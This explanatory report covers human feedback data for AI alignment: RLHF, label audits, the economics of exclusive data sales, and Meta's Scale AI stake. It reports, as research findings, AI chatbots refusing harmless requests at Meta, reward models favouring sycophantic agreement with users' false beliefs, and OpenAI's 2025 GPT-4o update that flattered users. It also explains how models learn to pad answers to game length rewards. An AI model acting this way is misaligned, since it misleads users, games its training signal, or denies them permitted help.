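# Who controls the human feedback data used to align AI models

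## What human feedback data is and why alignment researchers need it

Human feedback data consists of people's judgements of AI outputs and the conversations those judgements come from. AI companies collect it for alignment, which *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as making AI systems act in line with human values, preferences and goals.

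Developers need human feedback data because of how they build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. They first train a model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The model absorbs a great deal this way but is still poor at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced George W. Bush's name and then ran on about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Later training has to teach the model what people want from an answer. Nobody has managed to write that down as a formula, so developers ask people. It helps that judging is easier than writing. Someone who could never write a good poem can often say which of two poems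 is better.

### The kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Since bats are blind, how do they find food?" Bats can see. Answer A corrects the mistake and then explains how echoes help many bats find food. Answer B accepts the mistake and gives the same explanation. A company could record people's reactions to these answers in several forms.

| Kind of record | Invented example |
|---|---|
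| Pairwise preference | A labeller reads both answers and marks A as the better one. |
| Rating | A labeller sees only answer A and gives it 4 out of 5. |
| Rubric (an expert's scoring guide) | A zoologist allots 5 points for saying that bats can see and 3 for explaining echoes, and takes off 1 for padding. |
| Conversation log | The company stores the question, answer A, and the user's reply that a teacher once told them otherwise. |
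| Product signal | The user taps thumbs-down under answer A. |

Most preference training uses pairwise comparisons. Some labelling forms offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, which forced labellers to choose. Developers then usually discard how strongly the labeller preferred an answer and keep only which one won. Ratings tend to serve as background information. Rubrics suit questions that have no single right answer but for which an expert can list the features of a good one, and language models now write many of these rubrics.

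Product signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting five signals: whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and a written comment. The signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, and the team kept the preferences of trained annotators as its main guide. In the bat example, the user's thumbs-down counts against the correct answer, which suggests one reason for the noise.

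### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to use pairwise preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, generates two or more answers to each of many prompts, and has people compare the answers.

Next, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of an answer into a single number, the reward *r*. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

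P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Say the reward model gives answer A a 2 and answer B a 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that A will win with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would lead to the same prediction.

Fitting means adjusting the rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, in which case the rewards change more.

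In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally penalize the language model for straying too far from its starting version, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), still needs the human comparisons but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

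The single number is the weak point because it combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the labeller's own taste, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course built on the textbook. The developer then trains the model hard to raise that number.

### Why old data loses value

Feedback is "on-policy" when it concerns answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that produces the answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a strict definition that includes only answers from the current model or a recently saved version of it. Lambert notes a looser usage that also includes answers from other models in the same family.

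Using other people's feedback data causes problems in the last step of RLHF. That step pushes the model towards answers unlike those the labellers judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives length as an example. If longer answers often won in the data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers. A developer who labels the new model's answers can catch this. With an old public dataset, the mismatch exists from the start of training because the answers came from other models, often much weaker ones.

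*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) found, in a test at Amazon's translation service, that old feedback could still improve a newer model, but not through standard DPO. The feedback was human editors' corrections to the output of older translation systems, and the newer model's unaided translations were already better overall. Standard DPO on the old corrections lowered the share of English-to-Hindi segments that passed seven automated quality checks by 0.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. A method designed for stale data raised that share by 14.9 points, and professional translators found a similar gain. The improvement came mostly in style and fluency, where the old corrections were still useful, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the automated checks. Translation is a narrower task than open conversation, so these figures may not apply there.

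A second experiment concerns the use of someone else's reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one language model against each of 17 reward models. Any decent reward model worked about equally well if it came from the same model lineage as the language model and had been trained on similar prompts. If either condition was not met, the results dropped sharply, even for reward models with top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than use the finished model. A group that has only a released reward model is therefore worse off than one that has the comparisons used to train it, because the second group can train its own.

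Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", and much of the evidence for it is what companies do. Consistent with this, Meta gathered new conversations and annotations as each of 15 versions of its character model went into use between January 2024 and September 2025. A firm with a popular product gets on-policy conversations every day from ordinary use, while a university group has to recruit people, host a model for them to talk to, and do it again for the next model.

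### What researchers do with it

Safety researchers can learn a lot about a model by prompting it and reading its responses. Feedback data also lets them investigate why the model behaves as it does.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the case worked out in most detail. A sycophantic model endorses a user's belief even when the belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the problem from human comparisons through the reward model to the language model. Its test uses all the comparisons in which one answer agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it, as in the bat example. For each pair, it calculates the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then averages the results. If the average is above zero, an ideally fitted reward model will on average score agreement higher than correction, and even light training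 against that reward model will make the language model more sycophantic. Simply counting how often each kind of answer wins can mislead, because a few pairs with very lopsided preferences can outweigh many mild ones.

The researchers then looked for the effect in public reward models. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of draws on those questions and fell on the rest.

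They suspect, but could not confirm, that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Checking this in a deployed model would require records of who wrote each prompt and who judged the answers, which outsiders seldom have.

A company that holds the feedback data can investigate whether it caused a model's behavior. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the early diagnosis in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal and other changes together probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Tests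 before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery, but linking it to the thumbs data required access to the reward signals, so people outside the company can't verify OpenAI's explanation.

Researchers also audit the labels. Yeh and colleagues re-examined part of a preference dataset published by Anthropic and sorted its unreliable labels into six types. Some were plain errors. In one conversation, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities, but the labeller chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Other labels were unreliable because the question was about taste, or because people wanted different things from an answer or had different standards. In the last two types, both answers were harmful,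 or both were wrong or irrelevant. The form had no "both are bad" option, so the labeller had to pick one anyway, and nobody could have found that flaw from the finished model's behaviour alone.

Audits of reward models also need unreleased human data, because a reward model may have been trained on test questions that are already public. Malik and colleagues therefore took about 70% of their 1,865 test prompts from unreleased chats with real users, who had consented. Reward models that led an older, widely used test scored about 20 points lower on the new one. The best model averaged 84% on the new test, but scored only 66% at identifying which answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

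Researchers also need to know whose values the data represents. PRISM, a research project, collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries to represent a wider range of values. Professional workforces produce much of the data for the most popular commercial models. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know who these workers are, whether they follow their instructions or their own values, or whether developers treat disagreement among them as noise or as information. Companies rarely release the instructions. OpenAI published those for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online. Outsiders need both the instructions and the labels to check whether a model's behaviour matches what the labellers were supposed to reward. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and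 the methods used to collect it.

Researchers also need conversation logs because people use chatbots in ways that test designers do not foresee. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. At Meta, the most common faults were refusals of harmless requests and stock phrases repeated across conversations. This repetition is very hard to notice in a single chat.

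AI models can now make many of the judgements that people used to make, and academic studies often find that these judgements work about as well for training. But AI judgements are a poor substitute in the research described here, which studies the human judgements and real conversations themselves.

### Three meanings of control

"Control" of feedback data can mean possessing the files. Meta possesses its users' chats with its AI characters, and anyone who downloads a public dataset possesses that data in the same sense.

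Control of human feedback data can mean possession of the files or a legal or contractual right to exclude others. A company often has one without the other. Lambert reports that the default contracts of data-labelling companies often forbid the buyer to publish the data it has bought. A developer under such a contract can train on the data but may not give it to a university that asks. A company with no exclusive right to its data can still keep others out by never releasing the files.

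Finally, control can mean deciding what gets collected. Meta's team had annotators rank answers by how engaging they were, asked them every time about false refusals and stock phrases, and limited any one character to 3% of the sampled conversations. Those choices limit what researchers can learn from the data. For example, the annotation form had no question about whether the characters made lonely users more dependent. A researcher with access to the conversations could hire new labellers to answer that question, but the preference labels alone would be of little help.

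## The economics of selling data exclusively

A company that shares its feedback data still has all of it. Economists call such goods nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of a million labelled images, which any number of firms can train on at once. The labour behind the data is rival, because an hour that a zoologist spends grading answers for one lab is no longer available to any other, though every lab could use the grades.

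### Why owners withhold data that others could use

Jones and Tonetti imagine hospitals training software to recognize skin cancer. If each hospital uses only its own patients' images, every version of the software learns from a small sample. Pooling the images would improve all the versions at almost no extra cost. But a hospital may gain too little from selling its images to be willing to do so, especially if a buyer could use them to take its place, a danger economists call creative destruction.

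Jones and Tonetti put this trade-off into a model of a whole economy. In the model, firms collect data as they sell their products, and data makes every firm that uses it more productive. A firm that sells its data is more likely to be replaced by a competitor, and consumers dislike having their data shared. The table gives the results for one set of assumed values.

| Arrangement | Share of a firm's data that other firms use | Welfare, as a share of the best possible |
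|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | over 99% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 93% |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 40% |

Even the best arrangement stops at 56% because of privacy. The numbers illustrate the model and do not measure any real economy. They depend heavily on the assumption that a firm selling all its data would face an extra 20% yearly risk of losing its market. If that risk is low enough, firms in the model sell more data than is good for consumers.

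Consumer ownership does well in Jones and Tonetti's model partly because they rule out exclusive deals. Otherwise, a firm would pay its customers for exclusive rights to their data, and each customer would accept at the right price. The outcome would then be the same as when firms own the data. Similarly, giving chatbot users rights over their conversations would do little to spread the data if companies could buy those rights back on exclusive terms.

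### Selling what the buyer cannot inspect

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a problem that even a willing seller of information faces. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until seeing it, and by then the buyer has it without paying. Any buyer can also copy the information cheaply and resell it, so one sale may destroy the owner's market for further sales. Without legal protection, the owner can secure a monopoly only by using the information alone, even if others could make better use of it.

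A lab that read a whole preference dataset to check its labels could then train on it without buying it. In practice, sellers can show a sample and buyers can go by their experience of similar data, though Arrow thought that relying on experience would lead them to buy the wrong amounts. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies that a buyer can often tell beforehand whether information is relevant, but is still unsure whether the seller has it and will deliver it honestly. For example, a lab may know that it wants doctors' ratings of medical answers, but it has to find out whether doctors actually gave the ratings.

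Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that nobody can tell by reading a dataset whether the people in it consented or who holds the copyright. They argue that these problems make brokers and other intermediaries essential, which raises the cost of every deal. The risk of resale would also explain why labelling companies often forbid buyers to publish the data, since one public copy could replace many future sales.

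### Selling to one lab or to two

Whether a seller earns more by selling data exclusively depends on how much the data is worth to a lab whose rival also has it. Suppose a seller has one dataset that two competing labs want. The numbers in this example are invented.

- A lab gains *a* if it alone has the data.
- Each lab gains *b* if both have it.
- A lab loses *c* if only its rival has it, because customers leave.

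Assume that the seller names the price and that a lab which refuses will see the data go to its rival alone. A lab offered exclusivity compares a gain of *a* with a loss of *c*, so it will pay up to *a* + *c*. A lab offered shared access compares a gain of *b* with the same loss and will pay up to *b* + *c*. Selling to both therefore brings in 2(*b* + *c*). Exclusivity earns more when

a + c > 2(b + c), which simplifies to a > 2b + c.

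| | Exclusive sale | Sale to both | Seller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 100, b = 40, c = 30 | 130 | 140 | Both labs |
| a = 100, b = 25, c = 30 | 130 | 110 | One lab |

*b* is low when the labs compete hard, because each then has to pass the improvement on to customers through lower prices or better service. It is high when the data helps each lab with customers the other does not serve. If *b* is at least half of *a*, exclusivity never pays.

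In both rows, the labs would be better off if nobody had offered the data for sale. A lab that buys exclusivity pays 130 for data that raises its profit by 100. In the second row, labs that share the data would each pay 55 for a gain of 25. In each case, a lab pays the extra 30 because it fears going without the data while its rival has it.

Before payments, the seller's choice is the better one for the two labs combined. An exclusive sale gives them a total of *a* − *c*, or 70, while a shared sale gives them 2*b*, which is 80 in the first row and 50 in the second. The choice does not account for the interests of people outside the deal.

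In the same example, a university wants to buy the data and release it openly, but it can pay only 2. The release would reduce what the labs pay by 5 and benefit the public by 50. The seller refuses because it would lose 5 to earn 2. The university cannot collect the 50 from the public, so it cannot raise its offer. The seller would accept if a funder contributed a little over 3.

A promise to keep the data private might also work. If the university had a 20% chance of leaking it, the seller's expected loss would be 1, so it could accept an offer of 2. But drafting the contract and checking compliance also cost money. If those costs came to 3, the seller would reject the offer even if there were no risk of a leak.

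Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most known licences for existing archives are non-exclusive, though exclusivity commands a higher price. In their table of 24 prominent data deals, the only content licence marked exclusive is OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the news publisher News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years. The other deals marked exclusive are corporate investments or takeovers and a legal settlement. Google's agreement with the forum site Reddit, worth about $60 million a year, is non-exclusive. The prevalence of non-exclusive licences suggests that *b* is often large for text archives. It is weaker evidence about feedback that a lab commissions for its own models, because most of those transactions are private.

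### How the law on scraping changes the price

A buyer that can get the data without a licence will pay less for one. Let *v* be the value of a licence to the buyer and *s* the net value of scraping, which means copying the data automatically from public web pages. If the seller has no other use for the data, a licence creates an extra value of *v* − *s*. Splitting this equally gives a price of

(v − s)/2.

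Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licence is worth 100. Scraped data would be worth 90 after engineering costs, but there is a 50% chance of a lawsuit costing 60. Scraping is then worth 90 − 30 = 60, and the licence sells for 20, half the difference between 100 and 60. The price changes with the legal risk, even if the data and its usefulness stay the same. If courts make clear that scraping is lawful, scraping is worth 90 and the price drops to 5. If a lawsuit becomes certain, scraping is worth 30 and the price rises to 35.

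Buyers and sellers of data still do not know how American courts will treat AI training on copyrighted work. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two 2025 rulings on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. One court held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but ruled against its use of copies from pirate websites. Another court found that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but warned that better evidence could have changed the result. Both cases concerned books, so they do not settle what a company may do with forum conversations or ratings.

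Website owners can also lower *s* by blocking the programs that copy their pages. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026), a study of 9,611 news and media publishers, notes that most AI access to web content is still unpaid and that publishers can restrict it.

Individual users have almost no say in these negotiations. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) observes that one work in a huge training set often adds almost nothing. A lab can do without any one person's posts, so *v* − *s* for that person is near zero. The whole forum is harder to do without, and its owner collects the payment. Of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, only 7 pay the people who created the data.

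Outsiders cannot scrape private chat logs, but a lab can instead hire labellers, use public datasets or have AI models make the judgements. Let *v* be the value of the logs to the lab and *s* the net value of its best alternative. The logs' owner is also likely to have a use for them and may lose an amount *d* by helping a rival. A deal is possible only if *v* − *s* is greater than *d*, and splitting the gain equally gives a price of (*v* − *s* + *d*)/2. If *v* = 100, *s* = 60 and *d* = 50, the lab will pay at most 40 and the owner needs at least 50, so there is no sale.

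A safety group does not compete with the company, which lowers *d*. But its findings may embarrass the company, a leak could violate users' privacy, and the group has little money, so the sale can fail even when the research would be worth far more to the public than it costs.

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a content company that chooses how much data to share with an AI platform competing for its audience. The model allows the price to be negative, meaning that the content company pays the platform to take its data. It can be used to look for prices that leave both sides better off than no sharing.

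### What happens when one lab does the buying

In the pricing example, the seller had the advantage because two labs wanted the same data. Dai and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a single AI firm buys from many people. The firm wants to estimate the best answer to a user's question, and each person supplies a noisy signal of it. Some of the noise is individual and shrinks with effort. The rest comes from a common trend or bias, which affects some people more than others. The firm pays people according to their effort, and its revenue equals the precision of its combined estimate, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Dai and colleagues mention expert scoring guides in RLHF as one way real buyers measure quality.

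Nobody makes an effort if the firm can take all the data for free, and even if it has to pay, it pays too little. For someone whom the common trend does not influence, each unit of effort adds one unit of precision, worth 1 to the firm, and *h* units of effort cost that person *ch*²/2. The ideal effort for society is *h* = 1/*c*, where the next unit costs exactly what it is worth. But to get *h* units, the firm must pay *ch* for each one, a total of *ch*². Its profit, *h* − *ch*², is highest at *h* = 1/(2*c*), half the ideal effort.

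People who follow the common trend come closer to the ideal level of effort, reaching about 79% of it in a very large group of identical trend-followers. Their signals overlap, so even the ideal effort for each of them is small. Dai and colleagues call the larger shortfall among independent-minded people the "originality penalty". In feedback work, it would mean that a dominant buyer gets too little careful effort from the people whose judgements differ most from the crowd's.

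In a version of the model that runs over time, a better AI model makes the problem worse because people rely on it more when they write. Their work becomes more alike, and the next round of training suffers even though humans keep supplying new material. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for everyone and pays each person according to contribution. This restores the ideal outcome in the model, where the intermediary knows everyone's costs and contributions, but a real intermediary would have to estimate them.

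Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, argues that small AI firms lack the specialist staff and capital to negotiate and audit large licences. Volume discounts and early access can keep them out even when the contract does not mention exclusivity. Peukert proposes a licence set by law that would let any qualified developer train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee, with the largest firms paying the most. Fagan (2026) favours a narrower fallback, a standard non-exclusive licence for cases where owners are likely to withdraw valuable material and voluntary bargaining fails.

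These proposals would help most with material that developers can already find online. A copyright licence grants permission to use a work but does not supply the files, so a licence alone would not give anyone access to an AI company's private chat logs.

### When exclusive contracts shut out rivals

An exclusive contract harms competition when it causes foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or customers they need to compete. Chicago School lawyers and economists doubted that a company would often use contracts this way. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made the argument in 1956, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork later developed it.

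The Chicago scholars start with a customer whom the incumbent monopoly asks to buy only from it. Suppose the incumbent would earn 10 from that customer by keeping a rival out, while the customer would lose 14 by paying monopoly prices. The customer loses more than the incumbent gains because high prices also prevent some worthwhile purchases. The customer will sign only for 14 or more, and the incumbent will offer no more than 10. The scholars concluded that if customers do sign exclusive contracts, the contracts must bring some real saving.

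Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, found a gap in this argument. A rival often needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. Suppose there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15. Once 86 have signed with the incumbent, only 14 are left and the rival stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign has nothing to lose by signing, since the rival will not come either way. All the customers may then sign in return for almost nothing, although they would be better off if they all refused.

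The incumbent can also approach customers one at a time. In another of their examples, exclusion needs 90 signatures out of 100 and is worth 1,000 to the incumbent. Paying 14 to each of 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than exclusion is worth. But if the incumbent has already paid 70 customers, that 980 is spent, and paying 14 to each of the 20 still needed is worthwhile because it costs 280 and secures another 300 in profit. The remaining customers can see that exclusion will succeed regardless of what any one of them does, so they sign for nothing, and the incumbent earns 1,000 after spending only 980.

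Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) corrected and extended this analysis. They showed that an incumbent doesn't have to rely on customers failing to coordinate if it can offer them different terms. It can pay some customers well to sign, which leaves the rest in a weaker position.

The same logic applies to suppliers of data. In another invented example, a new lab needs at least three of five labelling companies to train a competitive model. If the new lab fails, the incumbent lab gains 50 and each labelling company loses 14, because only the incumbent is left to bid for its work. The incumbent can sign exclusive contracts with three of the companies and compensate them for their losses, which costs 42. The new lab then gives up because it has only two suppliers left, and those two companies lose 14 each without compensation. Compensating all five would have cost 70, more than the incumbent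 gains.

*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested the theory in an experiment with people playing sellers and buyers. Letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer them all the same terms. If the buyers could talk, exclusion was more likely when the seller could offer them different terms. Exclusion is therefore less likely among suppliers who can compare offers if the incumbent has to treat them all alike.

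In a 1999 reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen and colleagues agree that exclusion is normally unprofitable and say that it works only under limited conditions, such as when rivals need a minimum scale. With feedback data, much depends on whether a newcomer can create a new source. A new lab can pay to recruit its own labellers, in which case three exclusive contracts may only delay it, but it cannot recruit millions of users for a chatbot that few people have heard of.

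Some exclusive contracts may benefit consumers. The Chicago argument assumes that the buyers who sign do not compete with each other, but AI labs do. *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011) presents a model in which exclusive contracts lower final prices and raise welfare without reducing costs.

Commentators on AI licensing disagree about how serious the danger is. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warns that exclusive deals could form a "digital enclosure loop" that entrenches the leading developers. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025) replies that developers can choose from many open and commercial datasets, and that owners have an incentive to sell to both large and small firms. In the pricing example, owners have that incentive only in the first row. The reply is also more convincing for general text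 than for feedback on a lab's current model, because no open dataset contains that feedback.

### What exclusivity can pay for

Arrow pointed out that free distribution makes the best use of existing information but gives nobody a financial reason to produce more. This dilemma makes exclusive rights hard to condemn outright.

In the second row of the pricing example, suppose the dataset does not exist yet and would cost 120 to collect. An exclusive sale at 130 covers the cost, while selling to both labs for a total of 110 does not. If the law banned exclusive sales, nobody would collect the data, and researchers would have nothing to request later. The data may still not be worth collecting, even if the seller profits. The labs gain only 70 between them, so users would have to gain at least 50 for the benefits to cover the cost.

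Much feedback data is made to order. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this "commissioning", where a lab pays in advance for data that no one has. Their example is Mercor, which connects labs with expert workers and had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025. A lab has less reason to commission data if its rivals will get it for free.

An exclusive contract can help protect a lab's secrets. The prompts and scoring guides that a lab sends to labellers show what it wants its next model to do. Kenneth Arrow noted that information spreads when staff change jobs. It can also spread through a labelling company that works for two rival labs. Separate teams and a confidentiality clause might also reduce the risk of leaks, while leaving the company free to work for other labs.

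Neither defence requires permanent exclusivity. Feedback loses much of its training value as models change, so a lab could recover most of its investment before releasing the data. Researchers studying how labellers reward flattery could still learn from it years later. A delay would do less to protect users' privacy, which still matters after the model is obsolete.

### Learning from a company's own users

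A company with a popular product may not need exclusive contracts, because ordinary use gives it data that nobody else has. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways such data can help the company.

In across-user learning, a company improves its product with data pooled from all its customers, such as ratings used to improve the next version of a chatbot. The better product attracts more users, who produce more data. In within-user learning, the product improves for one person as that person uses it. For example, a chatbot may learn that someone wants short answers. A rival would have to learn this from scratch, so the user has a reason to stay even if the rival's model is equally good for everyone else.

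Manufacturers have long learned from experience, mainly how to make things more cheaply. In a 2020 version of the paper, Hagiu and Wright explain that learning from data instead makes customers willing to pay more, can be tailored to each customer, and can improve a product while people are still using it.

The size of the advantage depends partly on how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. Jones and Tonetti found that errors in image-recognition systems fell with the number of training images according to a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut errors by the same percentage. At the average of their five estimates, a doubling cuts errors by between 5% and 6%. If a small firm's system makes 100 errors on a test, a system trained on ten times the data would make about 83, and one trained on a hundred times the data about 69. The second step saves fewer errors than the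 first and takes ten times as much additional data. Conversations and ratings may follow a different curve.

Diminishing returns weaken the leader's advantage once a newcomer has enough data that more would improve its product only slightly. They help the newcomer less if customers switch over small differences in quality, or if the newcomer lacks data on rare cases that only a large user base produces. Returns also depend on the kind of data. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with more weeks of data on a product but hardly at all as the number of products in its category grew.

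When data ages quickly, a large archive is less valuable and a steady supply is more valuable. In a large field experiment on news recommendations, Peukert and colleagues found that personalization stopped increasing clicks after a day and a half without new data on what a reader clicked. Feedback on chatbots also ages, though more slowly. A newcomer can do without much of the market leader's old data but still lacks the data that the leader's users are producing today.

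Customers' expectations can also strengthen or weaken the loop. If people expect one chatbot to keep improving because everyone uses it, they have a reason to choose it now. But in a policy article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright argue that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those that keep people on the messaging service their friends use.

They also warn that forcing a leading company to share its data can hurt customers. For example, a company that must give its data to rivals may have less reason to offer low prices or free access to the users who generate it. Sharing the data with researchers who run no competing product would preserve that incentive, provided the researchers kept it from the company's rivals.

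## Data-labelling companies and Meta's stake in Scale AI

AI developers often buy human feedback from labelling companies, which recruit the workers, pass on the developer's instructions and check the results. In *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, Perrigo (2025) cites an estimate by Garrett Lord, head of the labelling company Handshake, that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data. Lord knew the market but also had an interest in making it look big.

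### How a developer buys feedback

Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, says the first difficulty is finding a seller. Labelling companies cannot organize enough good workers to meet demand, so they choose among customers. They favour customers with large budgets and new customers that may place big orders later. They also favour influential new customers, such as famous research groups, because they like to show off such clients. A group without money or fame may have to wait.

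After signing a contract, the vendor and the buyer agree on labelling instructions, usually long documents that set priorities and cover difficult cases. Vendors schedule work in popular fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a buyer whose model is late can't easily reschedule.

The data then arrives in weekly batches, typically for six weeks. In the first weeks, the buyer checks the labels, tightens the instructions and throws out more of the data than it will later. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert puts a small contract at roughly $500,000. Large ones cost far more. Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

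Inexperienced buyers do badly under this timetable. A buyer needs its training software and tests ready before the first batch arrives, or it can't tell the vendor what to fix. The buyer may spend the last weeks paying people to compare answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model. A large lab can absorb that loss, but one failed contract could use up a university group's whole grant.

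Some vendors also deliver less than they promised until the customer threatens legal action. Even a decent price can buy poor data. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Beijing developer's order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan (about $7) each. The main contractor kept 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan. The next firm passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did it got 1.5 to 3 yuan. Buyers usually inspect only 3–5% of a delivery, so contractors polished the first 5% and generated the rest with scripts.

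Large Chinese developers now test for this by training a model with and without a vendor's data, and they stop buying from vendors whose data makes no difference. Each test takes computing time that a small buyer may not have.

These contracts commonly ban open release, and the ban would bind a university too. The university could publish its findings but not the comparisons behind them, so nobody else could check the labels. A buyer can ask for different terms, but a vendor with more orders than it can fill has little reason to grant them to a small customer.

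### Meta buys half of Scale

Scale AI, founded in 2016, first paid contractors in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines pennies per task to label images or answer simple questions. It later recruited people with doctorates and nursing degrees, and paid them more. Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new "superintelligence" unit at Meta. Reuters soon reported, citing unnamed people, that Google planned to cut its ties with Scale.

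OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving too, but gave a different reason. A spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta invested (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Over the previous six to twelve months, the spokesperson said, OpenAI had found that Scale lacked the expertise OpenAI needed for its newer models, which reason at length or carry out tasks with little supervision.

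This fits an earlier Forbes report that the withdrawal had been going on for months. Just after the deal, though, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Meta's purchase may have hastened OpenAI's departure, but it was probably not the only cause.

The deal had not yet received regulatory approval when Perrigo's article appeared on 16 June. Its structure made a formal review less likely, because American law requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before large purchases of voting shares, and Reuters reported that Meta's shares carried no votes. The agencies can still investigate a purchase that needs no notification. The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, covers buying any part of a company if this may substantially lessen competition.

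### Lost supply or leaked secrets

The deal could have harmed Meta's rivals by denying them an input they need, known as foreclosure, but only if Scale's work was hard to replace. It seems to have been easy to replace. Lord said demand for Handshake's services "tripled overnight". Jonathan Siddharth, head of the labelling company Turing, counted $50 million in potential new contracts within two weeks.

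Both men were selling to Scale's former customers, and a Scale spokesperson accused smaller competitors of spreading false claims for their own gain. But later figures support what the two men said. Mercor, which began as a recruitment company, earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta was also a customer, so owning half of Scale did not meet all of its needs.

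New suppliers can also grow quickly. AfterQuery, which sells training data, was worth $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, a Chinese-language interview with two researchers in the field.

Leaked secrets were a more serious danger, because a labelling company can tell from its customers' orders what they want from their next models. Lord compared the labs to carmakers that would not want a competitor walking through their factory. Perrigo cites insiders who say the labs tend to arrive at the same methods eventually, so secrecy gives each of them a temporary lead. Meta was behind at the time and had much to learn from its rivals' orders.

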